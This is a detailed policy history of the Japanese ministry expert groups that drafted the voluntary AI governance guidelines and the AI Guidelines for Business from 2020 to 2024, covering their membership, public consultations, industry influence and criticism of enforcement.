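# The METI and MIC expert groups behind Japan's AI governance and business guidelines

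## The METI groups and their case for voluntary rules, 2020 to July 2021

Japan's main guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) for companies is voluntary. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) write it with help from expert groups. Each group is a panel of outsiders, mostly academics, company staff and lawyers, whom a ministry invites to discuss a policy question over a few meetings. A secretariat of officials and hired contractors prepares the papers and drafts, and the panel members' names go on the resulting report. These reports are not legally binding, but they can still influence companies because the ministry can base its own guidance on them and companies may not feel free to ignore guidance of any sort. Some people whose views informed METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) feared that firms would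 have to accept even an explicitly voluntary list as "a de facto obligation".

According to MIC, international discussion of AI policy took off at the April 2016 meeting of G7 information and communications ministers, which Japan hosted in Takamatsu. That October MIC convened its senior panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which published draft guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and guidelines for AI users in 2019. METI approached AI from the industry side, publishing guidelines on AI and data contracts in 2018. Rivalry between ministries was part of the reason for the split. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) quotes a member of one of the government's AI committees who described a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should own AI. On this account, MIC talked of an "AI network society" because it was responsible for networks, whereas AI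 as an industry would have gone to METI and AI as a technology to the education and science ministry. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what each ministry went on to publish.

A Cabinet Office council drew up the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in March 2019. The seven principles are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. They state values but do not specify what a company should do to follow them. Two government strategies, the follow-up to the AI Strategy 2019 and the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2020, therefore asked for a design of AI governance covering regulation, standards, guidelines and audits. A slide summary, METI's *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), lists the Cabinet Office's science and technology council, MIC and METI as the bodies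 responsible. The strategies also required the design to help the competitiveness of Japanese industry and raise public acceptance of AI, so the question the groups were given was not neutral.

Governance was a small part of these strategies. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Japan's 2022 strategy mentioned governance far less often than comparable strategies other countries issued between 2020 and 2022. The ministries' panels did much of the thinking about governance.

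### Two groups, two versions

METI's Expert Group on Architecture for AI Principles to be Practiced (the Architecture Group) held its first meeting online on 30 June 2020. Toshiya Watanabe, a professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, chaired it. On 15 January 2021 the group issued an interim report, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0* (2021). A successor, the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented (the Implementation Group), which Watanabe also chaired, issued Version 1.1 on 9 July 2021. The Implementation Group is usually credited with both versions, but the title page of Version 1.0 lists only the Architecture Group.

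It is hard to tell how much of the text came from the members. METI's *第 1 回 AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会* (2020), the agenda of the opening meeting, already lists a draft report among the papers, so members were reacting to a document from the start. The secretariat presented the draft again at the third meeting, on 23 October, according to METI's *第３回 AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会* (2020). The published minutes summarise the members' reactions without naming them, so readers can follow the disagreements but cannot tell who took which side.

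Much of the first discussion was about separating uses of AI by how much harm a mistake would do, which members favored because people don't much mind a wrong book recommendation. The minutes, METI's *第１回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020), also record a complaint that engineers and the public meant different things by "accountability", and that a guideline would have to specify to whom a company was accountable.

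### From shared goals to a voluntary guideline

Both versions make the same argument, starting with a definition of AI governance. The two groups defined it as the design and operation of technological, organisational and social systems by stakeholders, to keep the risks of AI at a level those stakeholders accept and to get the greatest benefit from it. Law is one of several such systems, and the accepted level of risk need not be zero. The groups used "AI" to mean machine learning of the kind already in practical use.

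The definition and the main premise came from another METI panel, the Study Group on a New Governance Model in Society 5.0 (Society 5.0 is the government's name for a future society that merges digital and physical space). In a July 2020 report, the study group had argued that laws with detailed duties cannot keep up with digital technology, and that they both fail to cover new risks and hinder useful products. It proposed goal-based governance, in which rules state the value to achieve and companies choose the means.

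Some members of the Architecture Group were unsure what "goal-based" meant in practice. The minutes of the meeting of 7 September 2020, METI's *第2回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020), record the answer that a goal such as fairness has no exact threshold for a firm to meet, and that government and companies monitor results together and improve them gradually.

The Social Principles had already given Japan its goals, but companies lacked a way to apply them in their daily work. Members of one industry group had tried to turn the principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed practical guidance to connect the two. The Architecture Group proposed an "intermediate guideline" for this purpose, to be written with a wide range of stakeholders. It argued that the guideline should not be legally binding, because a binding one could hinder innovation much as detailed regulation does.

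The gap between principle and practice shows that companies needed a guideline, but not that it had to be voluntary. The case for a voluntary guideline depends on the claim about innovation, for which the groups relied on the study group's reasoning and the views of industry, without comparing regulated and unregulated uses of AI.

Version 1.1 outlines three parts for the guideline: preparing the company (awareness, AI literacy), developing or introducing AI systems (a management framework, a risk process, a route for escalating problems), and running them (monitoring, internal audit, outside evaluation). It says that small firms and firms new to AI should not have to copy the governance of large, experienced ones. It also says that a supplier that sells AI to other businesses should not be held responsible for everything its customers later do with it.

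Checklists were more contentious. The minutes of the October meeting, METI's *第3回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020), record a report that people in the field did not want a binding checklist but would like a check sheet. Another remark was that some companies wanted a list so that they could adopt it without thinking. Large companies had also begun to draft their own lists and press them on start-ups, which then spent a lot of time producing evidence for requests they did not understand. The published report rejects the checklist and calls for guidance on processes and organisation instead. It also expresses the hope that companies will use the guideline as a benchmark of trustworthiness when dealing with each other. That could ease the start-ups' problem, or it could just give their customers a more official list.

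The groups preferred to leave rule-making to existing regulators in sectors that had them, reasoning that the safety concepts a sector had built up over years would still apply when AI was introduced. They gave cars and healthcare as examples. Japan had already amended its road traffic and vehicle laws for automated driving, and under the Medical Practitioners' Act a doctor is responsible for the final decision even when AI assists with the diagnosis.

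That left binding requirements across all sectors, which the groups called "unnecessary at the moment" in both versions. Their stated reasons are thin. One is industry opinion, which they took largely from comments that companies and trade associations sent to the European Commission in 2020 about its options for an AI law. Most respondents favoured soft law (guidance without legal penalties), and few liked voluntary labels. Many accepted rules for high-risk uses in theory, if their scope was narrow, but none favoured mandatory rules for all AI.

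The other ground is consumer literacy, which Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency was trying to raise with a handbook published in July 2020. The groups' own evidence weakens this argument. They cited survey results from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, in which 21% of consumers either had not heard of AI or did not know what it was used for, and 43% felt that they received too little information. They also conceded that better literacy would not be enough, because it depends on companies telling people what they need to know. That is a good reason to want the guideline but a weak reason to do without law.

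Between the two versions, on 21 April 2021, the Commission proposed a law with binding duties for high-risk AI. METI's Version 1.1 describes the proposal at some length and notes that European industry's opinions had not changed much. It keeps the January conclusion that, "at least at this moment" and outside some specific areas, Japan should govern AI mainly through soft law. It leaves the question of binding rules open and calls for the discussion to continue.

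The groups acknowledged that companies might have too little reason to use a guideline that nobody enforces. They suggested publicizing its business value, or giving extra points in government procurement to firms that respect the AI principles. A member had already mentioned in October that insurers give credit for such things when they assess risk. For monitoring, the groups suggested only loose tracking of take-up, perhaps by survey. They mostly left enforcement for later, but repeated the study group's warning that victims might go uncompensated. If nobody can establish whose negligence caused the damage, ordinary tort law gives no remedy. Product liability law covers only some cases, and the provider may have no money. METI's Version 1.0 lists these problems in January 2021. Version 1.1, which followed a public consultation, lists them again in July in practically the same words and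 comes no closer to solving them.

### What the consultation changed

METI took comments on the interim report from 15 January to 13 February 2021 and received 18 submissions from Japan and abroad. Its summary of 9 July, *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021), groups the main opinions under 14 headings and gives METI's response to each. It does not name the submitters or give the number of submissions that took each view.

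Two trade bodies supported the voluntary approach in published submissions. In *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021), the software alliance BSA agreed that binding cross-sector rules were unnecessary for now and wanted any future ones to target high-risk uses. Microsoft belongs to BSA, and an executive of its Japanese arm already sat on the Architecture Group. The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) took the same position in *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021) and asked METI to specify what each firm in a supply chain should do.

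Other respondents wanted the opposite. One said the guidelines should be binding. Another argued that without concrete indicators a company cannot know whether it has met the AI principles or even come closer, and that companies should accept the burden such indicators bring. METI did not directly answer the demand for binding guidelines. It replied that the interim report had already raised the question of effectiveness, and that the Implementation Group would look for ways to improve it once the guidelines were published.

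One respondent wrote that consumers worried that profiling and unfairly low ratings would lead to discrimination, and that the group's membership suggested it lacked their point of view. METI answered that it had invited members with a consumer perspective. In response to a related request for experts on discrimination and people from minorities, METI said it had added members to make the group more diverse.

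Version 1.0 discussed cameras that watch crowds all over a city and concluded that it might be necessary "to impose restrictions" to protect privacy, even where the purpose was crime prevention. JEITA objected to starting from restriction and proposed a replacement sentence about considering operational guidelines, so that privacy protection would not obstruct the social benefits of innovative technology. Version 1.1 replaced the passage on restrictions with JEITA's sentence, almost word for word. METI's published replies do not mention this change. METI treated the comment as a suggestion for sector-specific guidelines and promised to consider it as a future task.

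BSA had a smaller success with its recommendation of a paper on explainable AI from the US standards institute NIST. Version 1.1 added a discussion of the paper to its examples of non-binding guidance.

The trade bodies got changes to the text, the consumer side got seats, and the people who wanted binding rules got a promise of further study. Only two passages were amended in a report of more than thirty pages, and the main conclusion had favoured industry's position before anyone commented. But the camera passage was one of the few places where the Architecture Group had considered restricting a particular use of AI, and the revised report dropped it.

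### Who sat on the Implementation Group

The Architecture Group had 14 people including the chair: five from universities, seven from companies and two from law firms. METI's official list for the Implementation Group, *AI 原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 委員名簿*, gives 19 people including Watanabe. Thirteen of them had served on the Architecture Group. Panasonic replaced one engineer, Takenobu Aoshima, with another, Tomoaki Maruyama, and five seats were added. Two went to the heads of consumer organisations, two to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, and one to Kaoru Chujo, president of the company SoW Insight. One of the AIST members, Roy Sugimura, had briefed the Architecture Group on AI standards the previous October.

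| Type of employer | Members | New in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Naoto Ikegai and Mihoko Sumida (Hitotsubashi), Satoshi Hara (Osaka), Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (Keio) | None |
| Technology and electronics companies | Shunichi Amemiya (NTT Data), Katsuya Uenoyama (PKSHA Technology), Kenzaburo Tamaru (Microsoft Japan), Tomoaki Maruyama (Panasonic) | Maruyama |
| Insurance, audit and other companies | Yoshihiro Tsuchiya (Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire), Kazuya Miyamura (PwC Aarata), Takayoshi Kawakami (Industrial Growth Platform), Kaoru Chujo (SoW Insight) | Chujo |
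| Law firms | Tomokazu Saito (LAB-01), Shinnosuke Fukuoka (Nishimura & Asahi) | None |
| Public research institute | Roy Sugimura and Yoshiki Seo (AIST) | Both |
| Consumer organisations | Yukiko Furuya (Consumer Conference for Sustainability), Etsuko Masuda (Japan Association of Consumer Affairs Specialists) | Both |

Companies still held eight of the 18 places. METI met the request about consumers but, as far as the list shows, not the other request, since no member's listed affiliation is a minority or anti-discrimination organisation.

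The secretariat's three named officials were all from the Information Economy Division of METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau. Takuya Izumi coordinated information policy planning, Hiroki Habuka handled the international side of governance strategy, and Itaru Nomura was a deputy director. The contractor Mizuho Research & Technologies worked with them. This team was in place as the group moved from the report to the Governance Guidelines of July 2021.

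### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright, an anthropologist, sharply criticizes Japan's AI committees and calls the national approach "ethics-washing". In his view, the government produced lofty principles with little detail and no enforcement, drew them mostly from European and American sources so that they would be accepted abroad, and used them to reassure the public and raise Japan's standing. He argues that the focus on a bright technological future obscured present harms, especially discrimination.

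Wright worked from policy documents and from interviews in 2021 with three anonymous committee members. He places them on MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society and on the Cabinet Office council that wrote the Social Principles. He does not link any of them to the METI groups, but he notes that the same few experts sit on many of these bodies, so some interviewees may also have served on METI's. He mentions Version 1.0 only in passing. The interviews are evidence about how Japan wrote its principles, but the METI groups' own minutes and reports are a better source for what those groups did with the principles.

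That record supports his point about enforcement, and the groups acknowledged it themselves. He is also right about the appetite for international leadership, since both groups aimed to develop a model of AI governance for the world and promote it abroad, as Japan had done with AI principles. The charge of futurism fits poorly, because the METI reports cover only machine learning already in use. The complaint that principles never reach practice describes the problem the Architecture Group set out to solve, although in July 2021 it was too early to know whether a voluntary guideline would solve it.

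The criticism is strongest on discrimination. At the September 2020 meeting, a participant wanted the guidance to mention it explicitly, and gave the example of a mostly male engineering workforce producing systems that disadvantage women. The minutes also record the view that a different way of thinking is needed where lives or basic rights are at stake. Another comment was that Japan as a whole had never settled how to treat human-rights risks, and that a more senior body might have to do so before the group could go further. Version 1.1 discusses discrimination several times in its survey of foreign debates and laws, but its recommendations for Japan mention equality and bias only in footnotes.

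Wright also objects to the committees' membership. He cites a count by the researcher Arisa Ema that women made up 13.8% of the members behind the Social Principles, and puts their share of MIC's Conference at about 5%. METI's lists do not record gender, but they show that one group had no members from consumer organisations when it wrote about consumers in 2020. The group had two such members six months later, after someone complained.

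## The Governance Guidelines and how companies were to use them, July 2021 to early 2023

On 9 July 2021, the Implementation Group issued Version 1.1 of *AI Governance in Japan*, and METI published the voluntary guideline that the report called for. A revised edition, METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022), followed on 28 January 2022 and remained METI's text until the AI Guidelines for Business replaced it in April 2024.

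The Governance Guidelines show more clearly than the earlier reports who wrote them. METI names one of its officials, Takuya Izumi, as lead author and credits an appendix on agile governance to another, Hiroki Habuka. Naoto Ikegai of Hitotsubashi University chaired a six-member working group, which appears on the title page alongside the Implementation Group. The other five members were three lawyers, a manager from NEC and a partner at PwC Aarata. Neither of the Implementation Group's two consumer representatives was in the working group. The secretariat also interviewed companies and other organisations, and METI thanks 21 of them by name.

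The guidelines are for companies that develop AI systems, operate them or supply data for them, and they set no targets for users. METI explained the roles to one commenter using the example of a translation system. The company that builds the system is the developer, the company that offers it to clients is the operator, and anyone who only translates with it is a user.

### Targets and examples

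The Governance Guidelines contain 14 action targets, or 21 counting sub-targets. METI expects every company whose AI could cause a certain level of harm to carry them out, although none is legally binding. Each target comes with practical examples, written as short first-person accounts by imaginary companies of different sizes. Companies can adopt, change or ignore these examples.

The examples give companies a lot of discretion. Under the target on seeking outside opinions, one imaginary company sets up a committee of experts and another relies on its staff's contacts at conferences. A third, whose customers use its AI only inside their own businesses, sees no need to consult consumers or ethics experts. Four of the targets also let a company decline to follow them if it is ready to explain why.

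### The cycle, step by step

The targets follow METI's model of agile governance, which starts with an analysis of conditions and risks. Top management should understand the benefits and harms of the company's AI, including unintended ones, for example by looking up past incidents with similar systems. Before a full launch and again afterwards, it should find out from direct customers and other people the system might affect what the public will accept. Unless the likely harm is minor, it should also assess the company's "AI proficiency", meaning its experience and the number, skills and AI literacy of its staff. In one example, an operator assesses its proficiency only after users complain and it discovers that it knew too little about AI to communicate properly with its developer.

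The company then considers whether to set its own AI governance goals, such as an AI policy. It can use the Social Principles instead. If the potential harm is minor, it can go without goals, but METI still wants it to take the later steps as needed.

Eleven of the 21 targets concern the next stage, building a management system. The main one is gap analysis, which compares each AI system with the company's goals. Under the Guidelines, companies should use their industry's standard method if there is one. Operators should tell users about likely gaps and give them a contact point, and data providers should disclose where their data came from, how they collected and labelled it, and any limits on its use. Companies should also train their staff, share information about problems they can't solve alone, track how well this sharing works, and regularly collect news of rules, good practice and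 incidents.

The last targets in this stage are meant to spare users the burden of incidents. Companies should divide the work of dealing with AI's uncertainty to minimize total harm. They should also consider drawing up an incident plan and rehearsing it.

Under the Governance Guidelines, a company keeps records once its management system is running so that it can explain that system to outsiders. Operators monitor and log each AI system during trial and full use, with the developer's help. Companies should also consider publishing their AI governance practices as non-financial information under the Corporate Governance Code, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's code for listed companies.

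Someone independent of the management system evaluates whether it works. The company also considers asking for the views of shareholders, business partners, users, experts, non-governmental organisations and labour unions. It then repeats the opening analysis "in a timely manner", though METI sets no interval. The company redesigns the management system if it is not meeting the goals, and may have to change the goals if technology or public opinion has changed. One imaginary company reviews its risks on a regular schedule because it worries that haphazard re-analysis will cause "governance fatigue".

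### Measuring a gap in fairness

When a company finds a gap, it works out its effects and decides whether any harm is acceptable, based on the harm's severity, scope and frequency. If the harm is unacceptable, the company has to rethink the system. People from outside the project should take part. METI adds that it would be wrong to stop a project merely because a gap exists.

An appendix lists questions for companies to choose from. According to METI's slides on version 1.0, it contains 43 items and 136 specific examples, grouped under context, overall design, data, model and system, and operation and monitoring. The list is roughly the check sheet that people in the field had wanted in 2020.

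METI's questions on fairness cover all five headings. If a bank orders a loan-screening system from a developer, for example, both companies first look for fairness incidents with similar systems and check whether any group of likely applicants is known to face discrimination. Where possible, the developer picks a published measure of fairness and judges what range of results society would accept. It might compare approval rates for men and women and set a largest acceptable difference. The guidelines cite research by Fujitsu in which ideas of fairness in AI loan screening differed between Japan, the United States and Britain.

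During design, the developer makes its team as diverse as it can and adds a warning for results outside the range. If such results remain possible, it tells the bank and the users about them.

The data are a harder problem, because past lending records can be accurate and still reflect discrimination. METI asks whether the developer has avoided data that could entrench unfair discrimination, "even at the cost of the reproducibility of the real world". The developer then tests the model by varying each of the applicants' attributes independently and measuring how much the output changes, and discusses the results with the bank.

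When the system goes into use, the bank has to understand the warning, and ask the developer if it does not. Another reason to keep monitoring, given in one of the practical examples, is that the system may need maintenance to stay accurate and fair if its users start to differ from those the developer assumed.

If the tests show a difference in approval rates outside the range, a large company that follows METI's example has an AI Ethics Review Committee of people from outside the project decide whether the harm is reasonably acceptable. If it is not, the committee advises the project team to find a better way to develop and provide the system, and the team reports back. If that report is unconvincing, the AI governance officer takes the matter up with the officer overseeing the project. The example does not mention a veto. In a small company, the chief technology officer leads the same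 process at a meeting that includes people who aren't developers.

This improves on *AI Governance in Japan*, which had left such matters to footnotes. A company that works through the list will find it hard to overlook discrimination. But the company chooses the measure, the acceptable range and the response, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same system while both following the guidelines. A more detailed list might not fix this. According to METI's minutes of the Implementation Group's December 2022 meeting, one participant thought that companies could write checklists for the easier risks but that fairness was too difficult for a checklist.

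### The consultation and version 1.1

METI took comments on version 1.0 until 15 September 2021 and received 12 submissions. It replied to 60 points without naming the people who made them.

The first commenter asked what a company would gain by following guidelines without legal force, or lose by ignoring them, and worried that without such incentives nobody would consult them. METI answered that managing AI's risks was important and that it would keep studying incentives. Another commenter asked METI to write that the guidelines were not binding "at present", to make clear that parts of them might become law, and to introduce outside monitoring and certification. METI left the sentence on the guidelines' non-binding status unchanged, replying that it had not ruled out regulation of particular sectors and repeating that duties across all sectors were unnecessary for now.

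In nearly half of the points raised, commenters asked METI to be clearer or more concrete. They wanted to know when harm counts as minor, which areas are socially sensitive, and what agile governance would look like in a field such as cars. METI mostly declined to say, explaining that the guidelines covered every sector and that companies knew their own circumstances better. This is consistent with goal-based governance, but it leaves a company unsure whether its AI is harmful enough to need goals to decide alone.

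Some commenters proposed sharing the work through national arrangements for the independent reviews and free monitoring software that anyone could use. METI answered that companies differed too much for one solution to work and should act individually first. It also pointed out that the guidelines did not require an ethics committee.

Version 1.1 kept all the targets, and METI's replies to comments record changes to the wording of three. The target on sharing information gained a reference to fair competition after a commenter worried that sharing might undermine it. At a commenter's request, METI added non-governmental organisations and labour unions to the list of people to consult. A small edit clarified that companies could use their own training materials as well as outside ones.

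METI also limited the definitions of developer and operator to those acting as a business, after commenters complained that the categories ignored researchers and open-source programmers. It noted that goals could include increasing AI's benefits, drew on NIST's work to describe explainability, and deleted a diagram about AI proficiency that a commenter found misleading. These changes were minor, and METI did not adopt the requests that would have changed how the guidelines worked, which were for binding force, certification or firmer criteria.

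The Implementation Group discussed the replies and the draft of version 1.1 on 17 January 2022, eleven days before publication. METI's agenda for that meeting marks the draft and its annotated notes on the comments as unpublished.

### The group after publication

The group kept meeting, with mostly the same members. METI's list for December 2022 has 19 names, with Toshiya Watanabe still as chair. Junichiro Kita had replaced Shunichi Amemiya of NTT Data, and Hiroaki Kawabata had replaced Yoshihiro Tsuchiya of Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire. Takayoshi Kawakami had moved to another company, ATAC, but remained a member. METI's list of 1 March 2023 is the same.

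Three new officials from the same division, Tachibana, Iino and Ito, had replaced Izumi, Habuka and Nomura, so the guidelines' main author no longer helped run the group. The contractor, Mizuho Research & Technologies, stayed on in the secretariat. It also wrote two research reports for METI that dealt partly with AI governance rules, *令和３年度我が国におけるデータ駆動型社会に係る基盤整備* (2022) and *令和４年度我が国におけるデータ駆動型社会に係る基盤整備* (2023). Habuka returned in December 2022 as an outside speaker. METI's agenda lists him beside NEC's presenter, as a professor at Kyoto University and chief executive of the company Smart Governance.

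Incentives remained the group's main unsolved problem. At the December meeting, a participant reported that many people still wanted clearer procedures and rules, and suggested showing companies what could happen if they ignored the guidelines. Others wanted case studies, and one imagined a book of a hundred leading precedents on AI risk. A participant also warned against treating the guidelines as a safe harbour, since companies had already got into trouble over personal data by doing things that no guideline expressly prohibited.

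When someone asked in March 2023 about progress on the incentive problem, the secretariat said it was still considering government procurement requirements and a link to the Corporate Governance Code. The procurement idea was by then two years old, and no decision had been made on it. METI's minutes also record that it was studying what laws agile governance would need.

Another comment at the March meeting went against the original case for voluntary rules. The participant said many companies found it a heavy burden to work out their own best system and wanted to know what they had to comply with, and suggested that a binding minimum standard might be less work for them. The minutes do not show that the group as a whole had changed its mind, and in December someone had defended soft law as better for start-ups with few resources.

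### Evidence of use

There is little evidence that companies used the guidelines. The online marketplace Mercari, NEC and Fujitsu each described their own AI governance to the group, but the secretariat had interviewed all three while preparing the guidelines, and NEC and Fujitsu had published AI principles in 2019. Their practice may have influenced the guidelines more than the reverse. Fujitsu told the group that it sometimes suspended development when it saw a legal or ethical problem. NEC said it was hard to judge whether a company should go ahead with a socially useful system that still had a human-rights problem, or whether a company should be the one to decide.

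Hitachi is a similar case. *社会から信頼されるAIを実現するためのAIガバナンス*, a report in the company's technical journal, Hitachi Hyoron, includes a talk by Izumi on the guidelines, but Hitachi had already adopted its own AI ethics principles in February 2021.

A better sign of interest is one commenter's complaint in the consultation that audit firms had already begun selling assessments of AI proficiency and were using guidelines still open for comment. METI neither confirmed nor denied this and replied only that it was working to make the guidelines better known. The minutes of December 2022 and March 2023 give no figure for how many companies had adopted the guidelines, and at the March meeting participants were still asking for examples of companies putting them into practice.

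## Two ministries write one set of guidelines, 2023 to April 2024

When METI's Implementation Group met in March 2023, a company looking for official guidance on AI had three documents to read. Two came from MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society, according to the ministries' 2024 call for comments. These were the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* of July 2017, for developers, and the *AI Utilization Guidelines* of August 2019, for users. Both consisted mainly of principles with explanations. The third was METI's Governance Guidelines, on how a company should organise itself to follow such principles. All three predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

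The government responded to ChatGPT by creating an AI Strategy Council under Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. The Council first met on 11 May 2023, and on 26 May it issued a "tentative summary of issues" about generative AI. MIC slides from that September list the summary's seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal data, more sophisticated crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, use in schools, copyright infringement and job losses. The summary also raised the need to revise the existing guidelines. The government then told the two ministries to combine the three texts into one that businesses could easily understand.

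MIC's groups took up the job on 28 June. According to the minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回）合同会議 議事概要* (2023), the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai pointed out that METI's text dealt with how companies could check themselves, while MIC's covered more broadly the risks they should address. Takamura, an MIC official, thought the greatest benefit of merging was that one document could set out the risks and explain how to assess and manage them.

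Some members found the plan too narrow. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN thought the discussion focused too much on ChatGPT, and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative wanted to consider the risks of artificial general intelligence. Takamura answered that the first aim was to rush out something publishable by the end of the year, and expected people to find it inadequate and continue the discussion. Takamura also said that the government had not given up on binding rules.

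### The groups and their staff

METI and MIC acted as a joint secretariat, but each kept its own expert groups and its own contractor. The lists that METI and MIC issued in March 2024 show four bodies:

| Group | Chair | Members, including the chair | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Guidelines Group | Toshiya Watanabe, University of Tokyo | 18 | METI and Boston Consulting Group |
| Its working group | None listed | 11 | METI and Boston Consulting Group |
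| Conference toward AI Network Society | Osamu Sudo, Chuo University | 40, plus 3 advisers | MIC and PwC Consulting |
| AI Governance Group | Susumu Hirano, Chuo University | 24 | MIC and PwC Consulting |

The chairs did not change during the drafting. Watanabe also heads METI's December 2023 list, and MIC's lists of 28 June 2023 and 19 April 2024 show Sudo as chair of the Conference and Hirano as vice-chair. Hirano also attended the June 2023 meeting as chair of the AI Governance Group.

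METI seems to have set up a new body rather than renaming the Implementation Group. It numbered the Business Guidelines Group's meeting of 31 October 2023 as the first, and the call for comments names the two groups separately. Only seven of the 19 people on the Implementation Group's last list, from March 2023, moved to the new group, including Watanabe. Four more stayed involved elsewhere. Kazuya Miyamura of PwC joined the working group, while Kenzaburo Tamaru of Microsoft Japan, Junichiro Kita of NTT Data and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto of Keio University sat on MIC's side. The same METI division ran both groups, though Boston Consulting Group had replaced Mizuho as the contractor.

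The newcomers included people from companies that build AI or tools for it, such as Preferred Networks, rinna, IBM Japan and Weights & Biases. Tagui Ichikawa also joined, so his CSIS paper, a source for the history of Japan's AI policy, is partly an insider's account of this period. The two consumer representatives, Yukiko Furuya and Etsuko Masuda, remained members.

The working group had no consumer representative. Eight of its 11 members appear as lawyers on METI's December 2023 list, two of them from the firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu. The other three were Miyamura, Takashi Matsumoto of Deloitte and Hiroki Habuka. Habuka had worked on the Governance Guidelines at METI and now helped revise them as an outside expert, under his Kyoto University title.

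MIC's Conference was larger and more senior. Its members included the presidents of Fujitsu and IBM Japan, staff of Google and Sony, and the secretariat head of Shufuren, a housewives' federation. Half of the AI Governance Group's members also sat on the Conference.

Wright's complaint that the same few experts fill many of these bodies fits this period well. Matsuo, whose Council had asked for the revision, was also a member of MIC's Conference. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo belonged to METI's main group, MIC's AI Governance Group and the AI Strategy Council, which received the finished draft. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, sat on both the Council and METI's working group.

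How much these people wrote is hard to establish. Chizuru Suga, who headed the METI division in charge, said the ministries had put more than 100 experts on one mailing list and debated the text with them repeatedly. Members of METI's groups had been answering requests for comments since late June, four months before their first formal meeting. The ministries have not published this correspondence, and METI also withheld eight of the 11 papers for that first meeting, including the draft guidelines.

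### From draft to publication

The AI Strategy Council discussed an early version of the guidelines on 8 September 2023. MIC's groups discussed it on 30 October, as recorded in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第25回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第21回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2023), and METI's group met the next day. The Council's agenda for 7 November included an item on how to make sure companies followed the guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

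METI's group held its second meeting on 15 December. According to the summary, which does not name speakers, participants disagreed about whether universities and individuals who build AI without seeking profit should meet the same standards as companies. One participant thought they should, at least on safety, but wanted allowance for their smaller resources. METI kept the guidelines limited to businesses and agreed to mention that others might find them useful. Another participant found the Japanese word for "user" confusing and proposed "AI business user". METI kept the original word in Japanese, but the official English translation uses "AI business user".

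Participants again raised incentives, suggesting procurement standards, a reference in the Corporate Governance Code, and a mark for companies that followed the guidelines. METI had been considering two of these before the merger. The group left the remaining edits to Watanabe and the secretariat, and the Council received the draft six days later.

### The consultation

The ministries took comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. According to their published replies, they received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. METI's consultation on the Governance Guidelines had drawn 12 submissions, and MIC's 2019 consultation on its Conference's draft report had drawn 15. Much of the new interest came from people worried about their creative work. Publishers, broadcasters, record companies and artists' groups commented alongside the usual technology firms and trade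 associations. The Osaka federation of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination, also responded.

Individual commenters asked the ministries to ban training on copyrighted work without permission and to bring suppliers of training data within the guidelines. METI's older text had covered these suppliers, but the new draft did not. The ministries kept them out and clarified that whoever obtains the data is responsible for handling it. They also added a note that discussion of copyright law was continuing elsewhere in government. This made some sense, because the Agency for Cultural Affairs was already working on AI and copyright, but it meant the guidelines did little to settle these commenters' main worry.

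Industry's main complaint was about burden. In one group of comments, companies and trade bodies argued that Japanese firms tend to treat guidelines as obligations while foreign firms ignore them, which would put Japanese firms at a disadvantage. They wanted the principles to apply only as far as each company thought necessary. The ministries declined, but they did remove a statement that companies have a duty to use AI to improve society, and instead asked them to be conscious of using it for that purpose. They also softened a sentence on meeting stakeholders' expectations, at the request of JEITA and the business federation Keidanren, and deleted the term "confidential information" from one passage at Google's request.

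The ministries did not accept every requested change to the wording. Google wanted companies only to "consider" measures against AI-generated disinformation, but under the published guidelines they should take the necessary measures.

A more substantial criticism was that the draft recommended a risk-based approach without distinguishing high-risk uses from low-risk ones. A comment listed under the names of BSA and the AI Governance Association proposed that the guidelines specify which systems are high-risk, such as those that decide people's eligibility for jobs, credit, housing or medical care. Under the proposal, companies developing or introducing these systems would assess their impact and announce that they had done so. The ministries promised only to bear this in mind for future revisions. They gave the same answer to requests for a clearer definition of advanced AI and for roles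 that matched international usage.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a trade body, withheld its final opinion on the draft. It first wanted to know what laws and certification schemes might follow and whether the guidelines would amount to excessive regulation.

All the groups met together online on 14 March 2024 to discuss the results. According to the minutes, MIC and METI's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要* (2024), Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University reported that businesses often complained of too many requirements, and stressed that the examples and checklist items were only illustrations. Shimamura, a manager at NEC, worried instead that a company with high-risk AI could choose not to follow the guidelines. He wanted an incentive like METI's existing certification for companies that digitise their business.

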